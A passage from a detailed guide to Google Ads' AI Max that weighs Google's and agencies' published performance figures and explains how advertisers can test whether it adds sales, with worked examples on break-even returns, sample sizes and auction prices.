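| under-sink filter for hard water | Filters for Hard Water | Water quality guide | 40 | $60.00 | 0 |
| replacement filter cartridge | Replacement Cartridges | Cartridge range | 50 | $75.00 | 2 |

The company spent $115.50 on searches by people who wanted someone to clean a pool. No page on its website could help them, so it needs a negative keyword. The phrase match "pool cleaning" would block both "pool cleaning services" and "pool cleaning near me." An exact match for the first search would not block the second, and blocking every search containing "pool" could exclude someone who wants a filter for a pool house kitchen.

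Excluding the guide instead would be a mistake. The "Source" column shows that AI Max matched the pool searches by expanding the keyword "water filters", so it would probably still send the same people to another page.

The search about hard water, by contrast, is exactly what the company wants, but it leads to a guide with no filters for sale. Forty clicks without a sale don't prove that the guide is at fault. If 3 percent of the company's clicks normally lead to a sale, 40 clicks would produce none about 30 percent of the time. The company should add links to suitable filters in the guide. If more clicks still bring no sales, it can exclude the page so that final URL expansion sends people to a different one.

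At the next check, the company should confirm that the blocked searches no longer appear and look for others with the same intent. "Swimming pool maintenance", for instance, could still trigger an ad because it doesn't contain the phrase "pool cleaning".

### Complaints about visibility

Practitioners have complained since 2025 that AI Max makes more decisions than older campaigns but shows less about them. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads rolls out “AI Max” search match type* described performance data that had previously been in a "black box". PPC Land reported that advertisers struggled to understand why the software chose a particular search or piece of text.

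The reports could also be misleading. A December 2025 analysis described by PPC Land found that AI Max treated every keyword as broad match. If a campaign had only exact and phrase match keywords, Google credited some of AI Max's traffic to them. An advertiser could then misjudge how well its exact match keywords were performing, because the results included searches those keywords would never have matched on their own.

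Google has added a good deal of reporting in response. After introducing the "AI Max" match type, it added totals in September 2025 for traffic from expanded keywords and from website content, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads adds new reporting for AI Max campaigns*. It added the "Source" column in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI Max Adds Sources Column in Search Term Report* (2025).

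Advertisers have complained that they can't see what AI Max did or why. These additions address the first complaint much better than the second. An advertiser can now see that a search for a filter led to a guide, but not why Google expected the guide to produce more sales than a product page. Rare searches remain hidden, which is a particular problem because AI Max is meant to find long, unusual ones.

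In September 2026 Google announced a single report covering the whole path from search to result, and said it would give details later in the year. Schwartz reported that the aim was to make AI Max's value easier to evaluate. A single report would save advertisers time, but they would learn more if it also included the searches Google now leaves out.

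## What the published results show

The average gains Google has published for AI Max range from 5 to 27 percent in conversions or sales value, but none covers retailers' Search campaigns. Agencies have published their own results for those campaigns, and most are less favorable. Both sides have a commercial interest, because Google earns more when advertisers buy more clicks, and agencies charge for managing campaigns that Google wants its software to manage.

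### Google's averages

Google's *About AI Max for Search campaigns* says that advertisers who turn on AI Max in Search campaigns typically get 14 percent more conversions or conversion value at a similar CPA or ROAS. This figure, Google's best known, comes from internal data for 2025 and covers only non-retail advertisers. Google's *Reaching the right customers on Search* puts the gain at 27 percent for campaigns that still use mostly exact and phrase match keywords. A larger gain is plausible for those campaigns because they have more searches left to reach.

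Smarter Ecommerce's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Max for Google Search* (2026) questions whether AI Max raises conversions and conversion value by the same percentage. Google quotes about 25 percent more conversions but only 12 percent more conversion value for advertisers who change phrase match keywords to broad match. AI Max relies partly on broad match, so it would be odd if it increased both equally.

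In April 2026 Ervin added that Search campaigns using all three features average 7 percent more conversions or value than those using search term matching alone. This figure also comes from internal data on non-retail advertisers.

Outrank attributes the estimate of about 5 percent for AI Max for Shopping to Google's internal global data from 2026, and Common Thread Collective's *Google AI Max for Shopping Campaigns Is Expanding* (2026) repeats the estimate. Google gave no figure on its activation page in May, and neither does TechWyse's *AI Max Is Moving Into Shopping Campaigns*, a detailed account of the beta's help pages. Retailers therefore have the number second-hand and don't know which shops Google counted or for how long.

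*The retail marketers' guide to the AI-powered holiday season* (Google, 2026) gives another average, 15 percent, with a more detailed footnote. The figure applies to advertisers who adopt AI Max for Search or Performance Max and have enough budget. According to the footnote, the data covers only two weeks, from 27 February to 12 March 2026, and excludes retailers, although the guide is for them. AI Shopping Feeds' *Google Marketing Live 2026 shopping recap* had earlier listed the same 15 percent as a result "across advertisers".

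The footnote also limits the average to advertisers who got at least 30 percent of their conversions or value from text ads in Search through these products. Some advertisers who tried AI Max and got little from it would have fallen below that threshold, so the average is probably weighted toward those for whom it worked.

| Gain | Advertisers | Compared with | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Non-retail, Search | Presumably no AI Max | 2025 |
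| 27% | Search, mostly exact and phrase match | Presumably no AI Max | 2025 |
| 7% | Non-retail, Search, all three features | Search term matching alone | 2026 |
| 15% | Non-retail, heavy users of AI Max or Performance Max | Not specified | Two weeks in 2026 |
| About 5% | Retailers, Shopping | Presumably no AI Max | 2026 |

Adding the 14 and 7 percent would probably count some conversions twice. Suppose a campaign gets 100 conversions without AI Max and 114 with all three features. If Ervin's 7 percent applied to the same campaign, search term matching alone would bring the total to about 106.5, and the other two features would add 7.5. This breakdown is a guess, because Google doesn't specify which features the advertisers behind the 14 percent were using.

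The gains of 14 percent in Search and 5 percent in Shopping also don't show that AI Max works nearly three times as well in Search, because the campaigns and the advertisers differ. Shopping campaigns already find searches without keywords, so AI Max has less to add. A retailer with a large Shopping campaign and a small Search campaign could gain more from a 5 percent increase in Shopping than from a 14 percent increase in Search.

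### Smarter Ecommerce's two sets of results

On 6 November 2025 Smarter Ecommerce published an analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns. AI Max traffic returned about 35 percent less per unit of ad spending than other match types in the same campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types*. AI Max conversions also cost more, and the average order was smaller.

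The comparison is not entirely clear. In *Google AI Max is A TRAP?!*, an episode of the company's podcast, Ryan and Scharmüller gave the 35 percent as a gap between AI Max and broad match. A gap with broad match would be worse for AI Max than one with exact match, because broad match also looks for searches beyond the advertiser's keywords.

AI Max was active in only 12 percent of the 600 or more accounts Smarter Ecommerce examined, and took 5 percent of spending in the campaigns that used it. The company didn't consider the result damning, since extra conversions normally cost more in a campaign that already runs well. It objected to Google's promise of similar efficiency, but Google had made that promise only to non-retail advertisers, so results from retailers can't strictly disprove it.

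Trade publications have also widely reported that AI Max brings 13 percent more revenue at a 16 percent higher CPA. Both numbers come from Smarter Ecommerce's guide of 23 March 2026, which again covers more than 250 Search campaigns. In the median campaign, the sales value credited to AI Max equaled 13 percent of the value from the rest of the campaign. If the rest of the campaign brought in $4,000, AI Max would have been credited with another $520.

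Smarter Ecommerce calls this an "uplift" and notes that it is close to Google's 14 percent. But the calculation doesn't show what the campaign would have sold without AI Max, and the company acknowledges that the calculation doesn't account for sales taken from the advertiser's other campaigns. About half of the AI Max users it examined also ran both Dynamic Search Ads and Performance Max, so some of the $520 could easily have come from those campaigns.

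The median difference in ROAS between AI Max and the rest of the campaign was zero, with results ranging from 42 percent above to 35 percent below. Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC’s Data Reveals About AI Max Performance* reported that only 22 percent of campaigns came close to their ROAS target.

A zero difference in March is hard to reconcile with a 35 percent gap in November. AI Max may have improved in between. The two results may also be different kinds of average, since the podcast notes describe the 35 percent as an average and the guide uses medians. For example, the ordinary keywords in three campaigns might all have a ROAS of 4. AI Max might also achieve 4 on $100 of spending in each of two campaigns, but only 2.25 on $800 in the third. The median difference would be zero, but the combined ROAS of AI Max would be 2.6, which is 35 percent lower than that of the ordinary keywords.

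The medians for CPA and ROAS also can't be combined to tell whether AI Max brought in larger orders. ROAS is the average order value divided by CPA, so in a single campaign, a higher CPA with the same ROAS means larger orders. But the median campaign for CPA may not be the median campaign for ROAS.

In one client's account, which did particularly badly, almost all of the extra searches AI Max found were for competitors' brands, and they made up 69 percent of the account's Search impressions (the number of times its ads appeared). Brand exclusions could have prevented much of this.

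Smarter Ecommerce sells campaign software and agency services, which it promotes beside articles such as *Budget-limited campaigns after August 17*. In the notes to its podcast, *Growing Ecommerce*, the company concludes from the wide range of results that "active management is required", which is what it offers. To its credit, it published the March results even though they were much more favorable to Google than the November ones.

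### Two tests that look worse than they are

Xavier Mantica published the results of a four-month test on the same day as Smarter Ecommerce's November study. AI Max cost $100.37 per conversion, compared with $52.69 for exact match and $43.97 for phrase match. Mantica listed close variants, the searches Google treats as near equivalents of a keyword, separately. They cost $61.65 per conversion for exact match and $97.67 for phrase match.

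Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI Max Underperforming Other Match Types* (2025) and PPC Land both repeated Mantica's incorrect statement that AI Max cost 90 percent more than phrase match. It cost 128 percent more than phrase match and 90 percent more than exact match. But AI Max cost only 3 percent more than the close variants of phrase match, which may be the fairest comparison because those searches also go beyond the advertiser's wording. PPC Land doesn't give the number of conversions, so chance could explain some of the differences.

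An earlier test covered about 30,000 search terms from several clients of the marketing agency Monks. In August 2025 the agency's director of paid search, Ezra Sackett, reported that "99% of impressions have 0 conversions", according to PPC Land's *Google's AI Max for Search campaigns deliver meh results, industry tests reveal*. He probably meant that 99 percent of impressions came from search terms that hadn't produced a conversion.

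This is roughly what to expect when traffic is spread over so many terms. If each of the 30,000 terms gets ten impressions, 5 percent of impressions lead to a click, and 3 percent of clicks lead to a sale, the campaign gets 300,000 impressions, 15,000 clicks and 450 sales. Even if every sale comes from a different term, 29,550 terms have no sales, and they account for 98.5 percent of the impressions. The campaign may still be profitable, depending on what the 15,000 clicks cost and what the 450 sales were worth, which the 99 percent figure doesn't show.

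Sackett called the results "meh" and advised advertisers to test AI Max on part of an account first, then try again later if that test failed. This was sensible advice for a product that had been available for about three months.

### Google's reply

Ginny Marvin responded to the criticism by arguing that advertisers were looking at the wrong numbers. According to Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google’s AI Max for search is actually working*, Google advises them to check whether the whole campaign gets more conversions or value at its target CPA or ROAS, and not to compare match types in isolation, because AI Max is meant to find additional sales. Marvin told Smarter Ecommerce that the next conversion "might cost more than your highly-curated baseline keywords".

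Marvin has a good point. Google's average and Smarter Ecommerce's November result could both be true of the same campaign. The clothing retailer that spends $1,000 to sell $4,000 worth of dresses has a ROAS of 4. If AI Max adds 14 percent more sales, or $560, at a ROAS of 2.6 (35 percent lower), those extra sales cost about $215 in advertising. The whole campaign's ROAS then falls to about 3.75, only 6 percent lower than before, which Google could reasonably call similar.

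The match-type figures are also unreliable because Google's reports sometimes attribute AI Max's traffic to exact match keywords, and the reverse can happen too. In PPC Land's *Google clarifies AI Max attribution discrepancies*, Marvin explained that a person who types "dayca" into Google Maps may see the suggestion "daycare near me" with an ad beside it. That match can be attributed to AI Max even if "daycare near me" is one of the advertiser's exact match keywords.

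But a campaign can do well overall while its extra sales lose money. If the clothing retailer keeps 35 percent of the price of each dress after all costs except advertising, it keeps $196 of the additional $560. It spent $215 on advertising to get those sales, so it lost $19 on them, even though its overall ROAS still looks good. The retailer needs to compare the extra sales with the extra spending as well as check the campaign's average.

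A gain in one campaign does not prove that the business sold more. Search Engine Land's *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance* gives the best evidence on this so far. Its author, Andy Goodwin, leads paid search at the agency Brainlabs, which ran the tests over nine months for 16 advertisers with mature accounts. The tested campaigns gained an average of 7 percent in conversion value from searches they had never reached before. But only 46 percent of those searches were new to the advertiser's account; its other campaigns had already reached the rest.

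Goodwin estimates the real gain at about 3 percent, which is 46 percent of 7, assuming that new and old searches were equally valuable. Goodwin still considers this a great result for accounts that already used a lot of broad match. It is less than half the gain an advertiser would see by following Marvin's advice and looking at one campaign.

Marvin's approach is better than comparing match types, but the advertiser should apply it to the whole account and estimate what would have happened without AI Max.

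### Which accounts and features do best

Google and the agencies largely agree on which accounts have the most to gain. Marvin expects the biggest improvement in accounts that use mostly exact and phrase match, and less in those that already use broad match or Dynamic Search Ads. Patrick Kearney of the media agency Roast, quoted in Digiday, said clients with broader keywords saw no significant improvement, while those that had bid on very narrow searches found the matching useful. All of Brainlabs' successful tests were in accounts with few or no Dynamic Search Ads.

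They disagree more about the features that change ads and landing pages. Brainlabs found that campaigns using all three Search features had a 40 percent higher success rate than those using search term matching alone, which fits Ervin's claim. With only 23 tests, though, two or three results could account for the difference. For example, seven successes out of ten is a 40 percent higher rate than five out of ten. By contrast, Sam Clarke of the agency Crossmedia told Digiday that turning off generated text and automatic landing pages "has produced good results".

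Brainlabs also has evidence that generated text can improve Google's rating of an ad. It looked at Quality Score, Google's 1-to-10 rating of an ad and its landing page, for searches that exactly matched a keyword both before and after the change. The average rose from 6.8 to 7.3, mostly because the ads were more relevant. This supports the idea that AI Max could help an advertiser win searches it was already eligible for, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

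Two reports raise concerns about the cost and quality of clicks. In Digiday's *‘CPC pain is real’*, four media buyers reported that search costs had risen by as much as 15 percent for some clients in AI Max's first year. Costs could have risen for other reasons, including stronger competition. In August 2026, Lunio reported 72 percent more invalid traffic, such as clicks by bots, on retail search campaigns with AI Max than on those without, according to PPC Land's *Retailers on AI Max face 72% more invalid traffic, Lunio finds* (2026). Retailers that use AI Max may differ from the others in ways that affect this result, and Lunio sells software for detecting invalid traffic, so it benefits if advertisers worry about bots. A retailer can check whether its new clicks come from people who look around its site.

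### Google's case studies and Etsy

Google's success stories are much more impressive than its averages, which is expected because Google chose them. L'Oréal Chile doubled its conversion rate at a 31 percent lower cost per conversion and reached searches such as "what is the best cream for facial dark spots?" MyConnect, an Australian company that arranges utility connections, got 16 percent more leads at a 13 percent lower cost. MyConnect already used broad match, so its result shows that such accounts can do well, but not how often they do.

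Google's holiday guide features Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, which used AI Max to tailor its ad headlines to people's searches. During the 2025 holiday season, the total value of goods Etsy sold through unbranded Search ads, which appear on searches that don't name Etsy, rose 36 percent from the year before. Google describes the increase as "partially attributed to AI Max".

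The word "partially" leaves AI Max's share of the increase unknown. If these ads produced $100 in sales in 2024 and $136 in 2025, AI Max might have contributed anywhere from $1 to $35 of the increase. Etsy was also running shoppable YouTube videos, and it may have changed its budget, bids or website between the two seasons. Shoppers may simply have bought more. Google credits a 21 percent rise in new buyers jointly to AI Max and Etsy's data setup, so AI Max's share of that rise is also unknown.

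The guide doesn't compare similar searches with and without AI Max during the same season, so it doesn't show what AI Max contributed to Etsy's results. It also has no footnote for those results. Rijo (2026), in *Etsy gains 36% in holiday sales, partly credited to Google AI Max*, found other problems with the guide's sources. For example, the footnote for a claim that AI Overviews has 2.5 billion monthly users leads to a survey of 1,275 American shoppers, probably because someone misnumbered the footnotes. Readers could also take Rijo's headline to mean that all of Etsy's holiday sales rose by 36 percent, but Google's sentence is about Etsy's unbranded Search ads.

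The Etsy case is not evidence about AI Max for Shopping, which Google didn't announce until the following April.

### Results from the Shopping and travel betas

Common Thread Collective dates the wider release of AI Max for Shopping to 24 July 2026. More than four months later, the 5 percent average is still the main published evidence of how well it works. Agencies have described its settings and reports in detail but have released little about sales. This may be partly because Google has confidentiality rules for betas and many retailers avoid major changes before the holidays.

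Smarter Ecommerce's results for Search suggest that individual retailers could do much better or worse than the 5 percent average, but those results can't show how large the differences would be in Shopping.

Travel companies have even less published evidence to rely on. Google's main help page for AI Max says Search campaigns for Travel help "to boost performance and reach" but gives no number. AI Shopping Feeds lists a 24 percent increase in return on ad spend for Lufthansa Group with AI Max, which Google presented in May 2026, and a 65 percent increase in IKEA's clicks from unbranded searches. The Lufthansa figure predates the open travel beta, and the list doesn't show whether the airline group used a travel feed. A hotel that moves to the new campaigns this winter has no published average to compare its bookings with, only Google's 2024 figure for clicks on the older travel formats.

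## Testing whether it adds sales

No published average fits most shops or hotels, so an advertiser has to run its own test to learn what AI Max adds. The basic method is to run ads with AI Max for some people and without it for others during the same weeks, then compare the two groups' sales and advertising costs. Without a comparison group, the advertiser can't tell how many sales would have happened without AI Max.

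### What eBay learned by stopping its ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports field experiments at eBay in which the returns from the company's search ads were a fraction of what conventional estimates suggested. People who are about to buy something tend to search for it and click on ads, so the usual estimates credited the ads with purchases those people would have made anyway.

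Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. People who searched for eBay and saw no ad could still click on its free listing. According to the *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"*, clicks from Microsoft's MSN to eBay were 5.6 percent lower after eBay stopped buying those ads there. Because clicks also vary with the season, Blake and colleagues used clicks from Google, where eBay was still buying ads on its name, as a control.

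On other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't affect, so the average return was negative. A little-known shop may well do better than eBay, because more of the people who click on its ads are new to it.

AI Max can create the same problem within an advertiser's own account, as the overlap in Brainlabs' tests suggests.

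### The outcome and the break-even return

Before the test starts, the advertiser should choose the outcome that will decide it. For a shop, the best choice is usually profit after ad spend, calculated from sales across the whole account. Google's *Build strategic A/B tests to grow your ad performance* (2026) similarly recommends measuring qualified conversions instead of "shallow proxies". Smarter Ecommerce suggests measuring both clicks and conversions when testing text customization. The click rate may help explain the result but shouldn't decide it.

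Smarter Ecommerce also suggests limiting the test to one category, campaign or group of products with similar profit margins. Similar margins are convenient because the products then have the same break-even return, which is the sales value that each extra dollar of advertising must bring in to pay for itself:

Break-even return = 1 ÷ gross margin

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the shop has paid for the goods. If delivery, card fees and returns are significant costs, the shop should subtract them too. At a 30 percent margin, each dollar of sales leaves 30 cents, so a dollar of advertising has to produce $3.33 in sales (1 ÷ 0.30) to break even.

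Suppose a shop splits its traffic equally and gets these results, which are invented.

| | Without AI Max | With AI Max | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad spending | $50,000 | $56,000 | +$6,000 |
| Sales | $250,000 | $268,000 | +$18,000 |
| ROAS | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Left after paying for goods (30%) | $75,000 | $80,400 | +$5,400 |
| Profit after advertising | $25,000 | $24,400 | −$600 |

The shop's added return, which is the extra sales divided by the extra spending, was $18,000 ÷ $6,000 = 3.0. That is below the break-even of 3.33, so the shop earned $600 less. It could easily miss this loss and judge AI Max a success, because sales rose 7.2 percent and ROAS barely fell.

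The result is worse if AI Max took some of those sales from another campaign. Say $5,000 of the $18,000 would otherwise have come through the shop's Performance Max campaign, whose spending didn't change. The shop gained only $13,000 in sales, so the added return was $13,000 ÷ $6,000 = 2.17. Profit fell by $2,100, to $22,900. The shop would see this only by comparing whole accounts.

A shop in this position could raise its target ROAS and test again. The higher target should remove the most expensive of the extra sales. The shop might also accept a small loss if AI Max brings in new customers who tend to return. In that case, it should decide what a new customer is worth before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick a number that justifies the loss.

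### How many sales the test needs

Small gains are hard to detect because sales vary by chance. The typical variation in a count is about its square root, which is 10 for a shop that expects 100 purchases. As a percentage of the count, this variation shrinks as the count grows.

For two equal groups, the number of conversions needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 + g) ÷ g²

Here n is the number of conversions in the group without AI Max, and g is the gain the shop wants to detect, written as a decimal. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent in a two-sided test, which looks for losses as well as gains. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of that size. The 2 + g allows for chance variation in both groups. The formula assumes that conversions are independent, so one purchase doesn't make another more likely.

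For a 5 percent gain, the calculation is 7.84 × 2.05 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,400 conversions per group. For a 14 percent gain, it is 7.84 × 2.14 ÷ 0.0196, or about 860.

The table shows the formula's results for three of Google's published averages, for a small shop with 20 purchases a week and a large one with 1,000. Each shop's purchases are split between the two groups.

| Gain to detect | Conversions per group | Small shop | Large shop |
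|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,400 | About 12 years | 13 weeks |
| 14% | 860 | 86 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 27% | 240 | 24 weeks | Under a week |

The small shop can't realistically detect the 5 percent average that Outrank reported for AI Max for Shopping. It can rule out a disaster, but otherwise has to rely on judgment and its routine reports. The large shop should still run its test for more than two weeks, because shopping habits vary over the month and some people take weeks to decide.

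**Testing sales value takes more data** than testing the number of conversions because orders also vary in size. A few large orders that happen to fall in one group can hide a real gain or create a false one. If the extra sales come from more orders of the usual sizes, the shop multiplies n by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of order value divided by its average. If the standard deviation equals the average, as it might in a shop selling both pillowcases and mattresses, c is 1 and the required number of orders doubles. Detecting a 5 percent gain in sales value then takes about 12,900 orders per group.

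Profit is even harder to establish. Suppose every order in the worked example was worth $100, so that the groups had 2,500 and 2,680 orders. The 95 percent range for the gain runs from about 39 to 321 orders, or $3,900 to $32,100. Dividing that by the extra $6,000 of spending gives an added return between 0.65 and 5.35. The shop could be fairly confident that AI Max increased sales, but it wouldn't know whether the increase paid for itself. Finding out would require a longer test or a larger shop.

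Google recommends 80 percent confidence for small adjustments and 95 percent for major changes. At 80 percent confidence, a feature that does nothing will appear to increase sales about one time in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for generated titles, which are easy to reverse. Text ads and new landing pages change the campaign much more, so they warrant 95 percent confidence.

### Splitting traffic with Google's experiments

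Google has a purpose-built test for ordinary Search campaigns, which runs AI Max on part of an existing campaign's traffic and leaves it off for the rest (*About AI Max experiments*). Google's developer guide, *Intra-campaign experiments*, says the split is always 50/50. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads 1-Click AI Max Experiment* that some advertisers may also find a ready-made version of the test on their Recommendations page.

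A campaign can't run the test if it already uses generated text, shares its budget, or belongs to a portfolio bidding strategy, in which several campaigns share one automated bidding goal. Since October 2026, Google has also rejected the test for campaigns that already have AI Max on, according to its *Release notes* for developers. An advertiser that Google upgraded automatically in September would have to turn AI Max off before running the test.

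Google documents no equivalent test for Shopping campaigns, and its travel campaigns are difficult to test for other reasons.

| Google's test | What it compares | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Max experiment | AI Max on and off in one campaign | No | Not documented |
| Custom experiment | A campaign and an altered copy | No | Possibly older Hotel campaigns |
| Campaign Mix | Groups of existing campaigns | Yes | Not Hotel campaigns |
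| Shopping vs. Performance Max | Two campaign types | Yes | No |
| Product data experiment | Different titles and images | In a limited trial | No |
| Conversion Lift | Ads and no ads | Not announced | Unclear |

Several of these tests don't measure whether AI Max adds sales. Google's *Set up Standard Shopping campaign vs. Performance Max experiments* describes a way to choose between campaign types, which can't isolate the effect of AI Max. The product data test compared different titles and images for a retailer's products and was open to only a few merchants in January, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads A/B Tests Product Titles & Images For Shopping Ads* (2026). Conversion Lift withholds ads from some people to measure whether the ads themselves add sales. Adegbola's *Google opens Conversion Lift to Search and Performance Max* (2026) reports that Google opened it to eligible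 campaigns of both types in October.

Campaign Mix is the best built-in option for a retailer that has access to it. It can't test a setting within one campaign, because both campaigns must already exist (PPC News Feed, 2026). But the retailer can make two new copies of its Shopping campaign, turn on AI Max in one, and pause the original. The test needs two new copies because the original's longer history would give it an advantage over a single new copy.

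Google's *About Campaign Mix Experiments (Alpha)* says that the same campaign can belong to more than one group. This makes it possible to measure overlap. The bedding shop could set up its test like this:

| Without AI Max | With AI Max |
|---|---|
| Shopping copy, AI Max off | Shopping copy, AI Max on |
| Half of Performance Max traffic | Half of Performance Max traffic |
| Half of Search traffic | Half of Search traffic |

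If AI Max takes sales from Performance Max in the right-hand group, the group's total will include that loss. Google recommends similar total budgets for each group, a separate budget for each campaign, and a test of at least six to eight weeks.

The shop should also check whether Google will apply the winning version automatically. This option is on by default in Shopping experiments, according to Google's *Experiments FAQs*. If the campaign has a target ROAS, Google applies the change only when both sales value and ROAS are higher. Without a target, higher sales value is enough. Under that rule, Google would turn on AI Max for the shop in the worked example, even though the shop was losing money on the extra sales.

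Travel campaigns present a different problem because their feed-based formats require AI Max. If AI Max were off for half of the traffic, those users would presumably see only ordinary text ads, so the test would measure the combined effect of AI Max and the travel formats. A tour company can probably use Campaign Mix to compare two Search campaigns for Travel, one with text ads and one without, though Google doesn't mention that campaign type by name.

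Hotels can't use Campaign Mix to compare an older Hotel campaign with its replacement. One Google page limits custom experiments to Search and Display campaigns, but Google's *Set up a custom experiment* includes notes for Hotel campaigns. Even if a Hotel campaign can run a custom experiment, the experiment couldn't test AI Max, because Hotel campaigns can't use it.

### Splitting by region

A regional test suits hotels and retailers that can't use Campaign Mix. It also measures whether total sales rise, which Google's experiments don't. Google Ads counts the sales it credits to ads, so if a shopper clicks a new text ad instead of the shop's free listing, the experiment records an extra sale even though the shop's own order records would show no increase.

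The bedding shop could run the test in five steps.

1. **Pair the regions.** Choose regions that Google Ads can target and that appear in the shop's delivery records, then pair those with similar sales and seasonal patterns. Avoid neighboring regions where many people commute from one to the other.
2. **Assign them by chance.** Toss a coin to decide which region in each pair gets AI Max.
3. **Copy the campaign.** Create two identical Shopping campaigns, one for each set of regions. Run both with AI Max off until their results settle, then record several weeks of sales and spending.
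4. **Turn on AI Max in one campaign.** Leave everything else alone, including the campaigns that run in all regions.
5. **Compare the changes.** Subtract the change in the regions without AI Max from the change in those with it.

Suppose sales in the AI Max regions rise from $100,000 to $112,000 over two periods of equal length, while sales in the other regions rise from $100,000 to $105,000. The shop would probably have gained $5,000 without AI Max, so AI Max added about $7,000. If ad spending rose by $3,000 in the AI Max regions and $1,000 in the others, the extra spending was $2,000, and each extra dollar brought in about $3.50 in sales. At a 30 percent margin, that is just above the break-even point of $3.33.

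Sales from the weeks before the change are a useful check. If one set of regions outsells the other by 4 percent in those weeks for no apparent reason, the shop shouldn't trust a 5 percent gain later. Local weather, events and competitors add variation that the sample size formula doesn't include, so the sample sizes it gives are minimums here.

Using all of the shop's orders also dilutes the effect. If Google ads bring in a quarter of the orders, a 5 percent gain in those orders raises total orders by only 1.25 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 100,000 orders per group. Most shops will have to rely on sales credited to ads across the whole account, and use total sales only to look for signs that paid clicks are replacing free ones.

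A hotel should choose its test regions by where guests live, because they all stay in the same place. The Lisbon hotel could pair German states, then run its older Hotel campaign in one state of each pair and a Search campaign for Travel in the other. The test would have to run before Google moves the older campaign. It would show whether the new campaign as a whole does better, but not how much of any difference came from AI Max.

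The hotel should also copy its bid adjustments to the new campaign. Google's October *Release notes* list adjustments for length of stay and check-in day as available for hotel ads in both kinds of campaign, so the hotel could keep its lower bid for one-night stays.

Still, a 40-room hotel is probably too small for a conclusive test. It can sell at most 1,200 room nights in 30 days, or 400 bookings if guests stay three nights on average. Even if ads brought in every booking and the hotel was always full, detecting a 14 percent gain would take more than four months. A full hotel also can't gain bookings, so it would be paying for ads to fill rooms that other guests would have taken.

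### What can spoil the result

**Changes during the test** are the easiest problem to avoid. The advertiser should leave budgets, bidding targets, ads and prices alone, run only one experiment at a time, and set the end date in advance. An advertiser who checks daily and stops when AI Max is ahead will often mistake chance for a real gain.

Google discards the first seven days from some experiment reports, but it says the learning phase can last 14 days. An advertiser working from its own data should therefore exclude the first two weeks for both groups. It shouldn't worry if one group spends somewhat more after that, because Google considers a difference of up to 20 percent normal and the extra spending is part of what the test is meant to measure.

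**People who appear in both groups** make AI Max look less effective than it is. Google tries to keep each person in one group, but it can't guarantee this for people who aren't signed in. A shopper might see the AI Max ad on a phone, then click the ordinary ad on a laptop and buy. Where Google offers the choice, splitting by cookie is better than splitting by search because it usually keeps the same browser in the same group.

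**Brand searches** can make AI Max look better than it is, for the reason eBay discovered. The simplest remedy is to exclude the advertiser's own name from both groups. AI Max experiments originally didn't support brand and location controls, but *Make AI Max work for your business* (Ervin, 2026) announced in August that they now do. Brand lists added during setup apply to both groups, and Google removes these lists if the advertiser ends the test without adopting AI Max.

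In June 2026 Google gave developers an option that makes product ads ignore a Shopping campaign's brand exclusions. This setting also needs to be the same in both copies of the campaign, or one group will get more sales from people who already know the shop.

Seasonal sales affect both groups equally if the split is fair, so they won't necessarily create a false gain. But a result from late November may not apply in February, when fewer people are shopping for gifts. A shop that instead compares the weeks before and after turning on AI Max can't separate its effect from that of Christmas shopping.

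**Delayed bookings and cancellations** matter most for travel. Google recommends waiting for one or two conversion cycles (the usual time from click to purchase). If the Lisbon hotel's guests typically book three weeks after their first click, a four-week test will miss many of the bookings its ads caused. The hotel should keep counting bookings after the test ends and assign each one to the date of the click.

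The hotel should then wait for cancellations before comparing the campaigns. Suppose the older campaign brings in 100 bookings and the new one 110, but guests cancel 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. The hotel is left with 80 stays from the older campaign and only 77 from the new one.

**Bidding that responds to results from both groups** is harder to prevent. If both versions of a campaign share a bidding strategy, the software uses the results of one to set bids for the other. Expensive sales from AI Max could lead it to bid less everywhere to meet its target ROAS. The group without AI Max would then sell less than it normally does, making AI Max look better. Separate bidding strategies and budgets reduce this risk, but a Performance Max campaign that runs in both groups will still use results from both to set its bids.

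Google's own changes can also interfere with a test. PPC Land's *Performance Planner gains one click apply to live Google Ads campaigns* (2026) noted that an advertiser testing in September would have faced new bidding behavior, automatic upgrades to AI Max and a new type of experiment at once. January is quieter for most retailers, but those that still use Dynamic Search Ads should first decide how to handle the automatic upgrades due in February.

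## What the expansion is worth to Google

Google gains when AI Max sells clicks that no advertiser would otherwise have bought, or raises the price of clicks that would have sold anyway. Google publishes no revenue figure for AI Max, so outsiders can't calculate either effect. But the way the auctions work explains why Google wants ads to match more searches, which its executives describe as widening the "aperture", according to Digiday.

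### More bidders for the same click

In a simplified second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the search engine's minimum price, whichever is greater. Suppose the pool shop's ad is the only one that matches the search "quiet pump for a small above-ground pool". If the shop bids $2.00 per click and the minimum price is $0.30, it pays $0.30.

Then a competitor turns on AI Max, which matches its ad to the same search with a bid of $1.20. The pool shop still wins but now pays $1.20 for the same customer, 90 cents more than before, even though it changed nothing in its own account. Google earns four times as much from the click.

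The effect of a new bidder depends on who was there before.

| Bids before | New bid | Price per click before | Price per click after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 | No ad | $0.30 |
| $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.30 | $2.00, paid by the new bidder |
| $2.00 and $1.50 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

In the last row, the new bidder makes no difference because two others already bid more. Google therefore has the most to gain from searches with few or no advertisers, which probably include many of the long, unusual searches AI Max is meant to find. Google's automatic upgrades can add bidders too.

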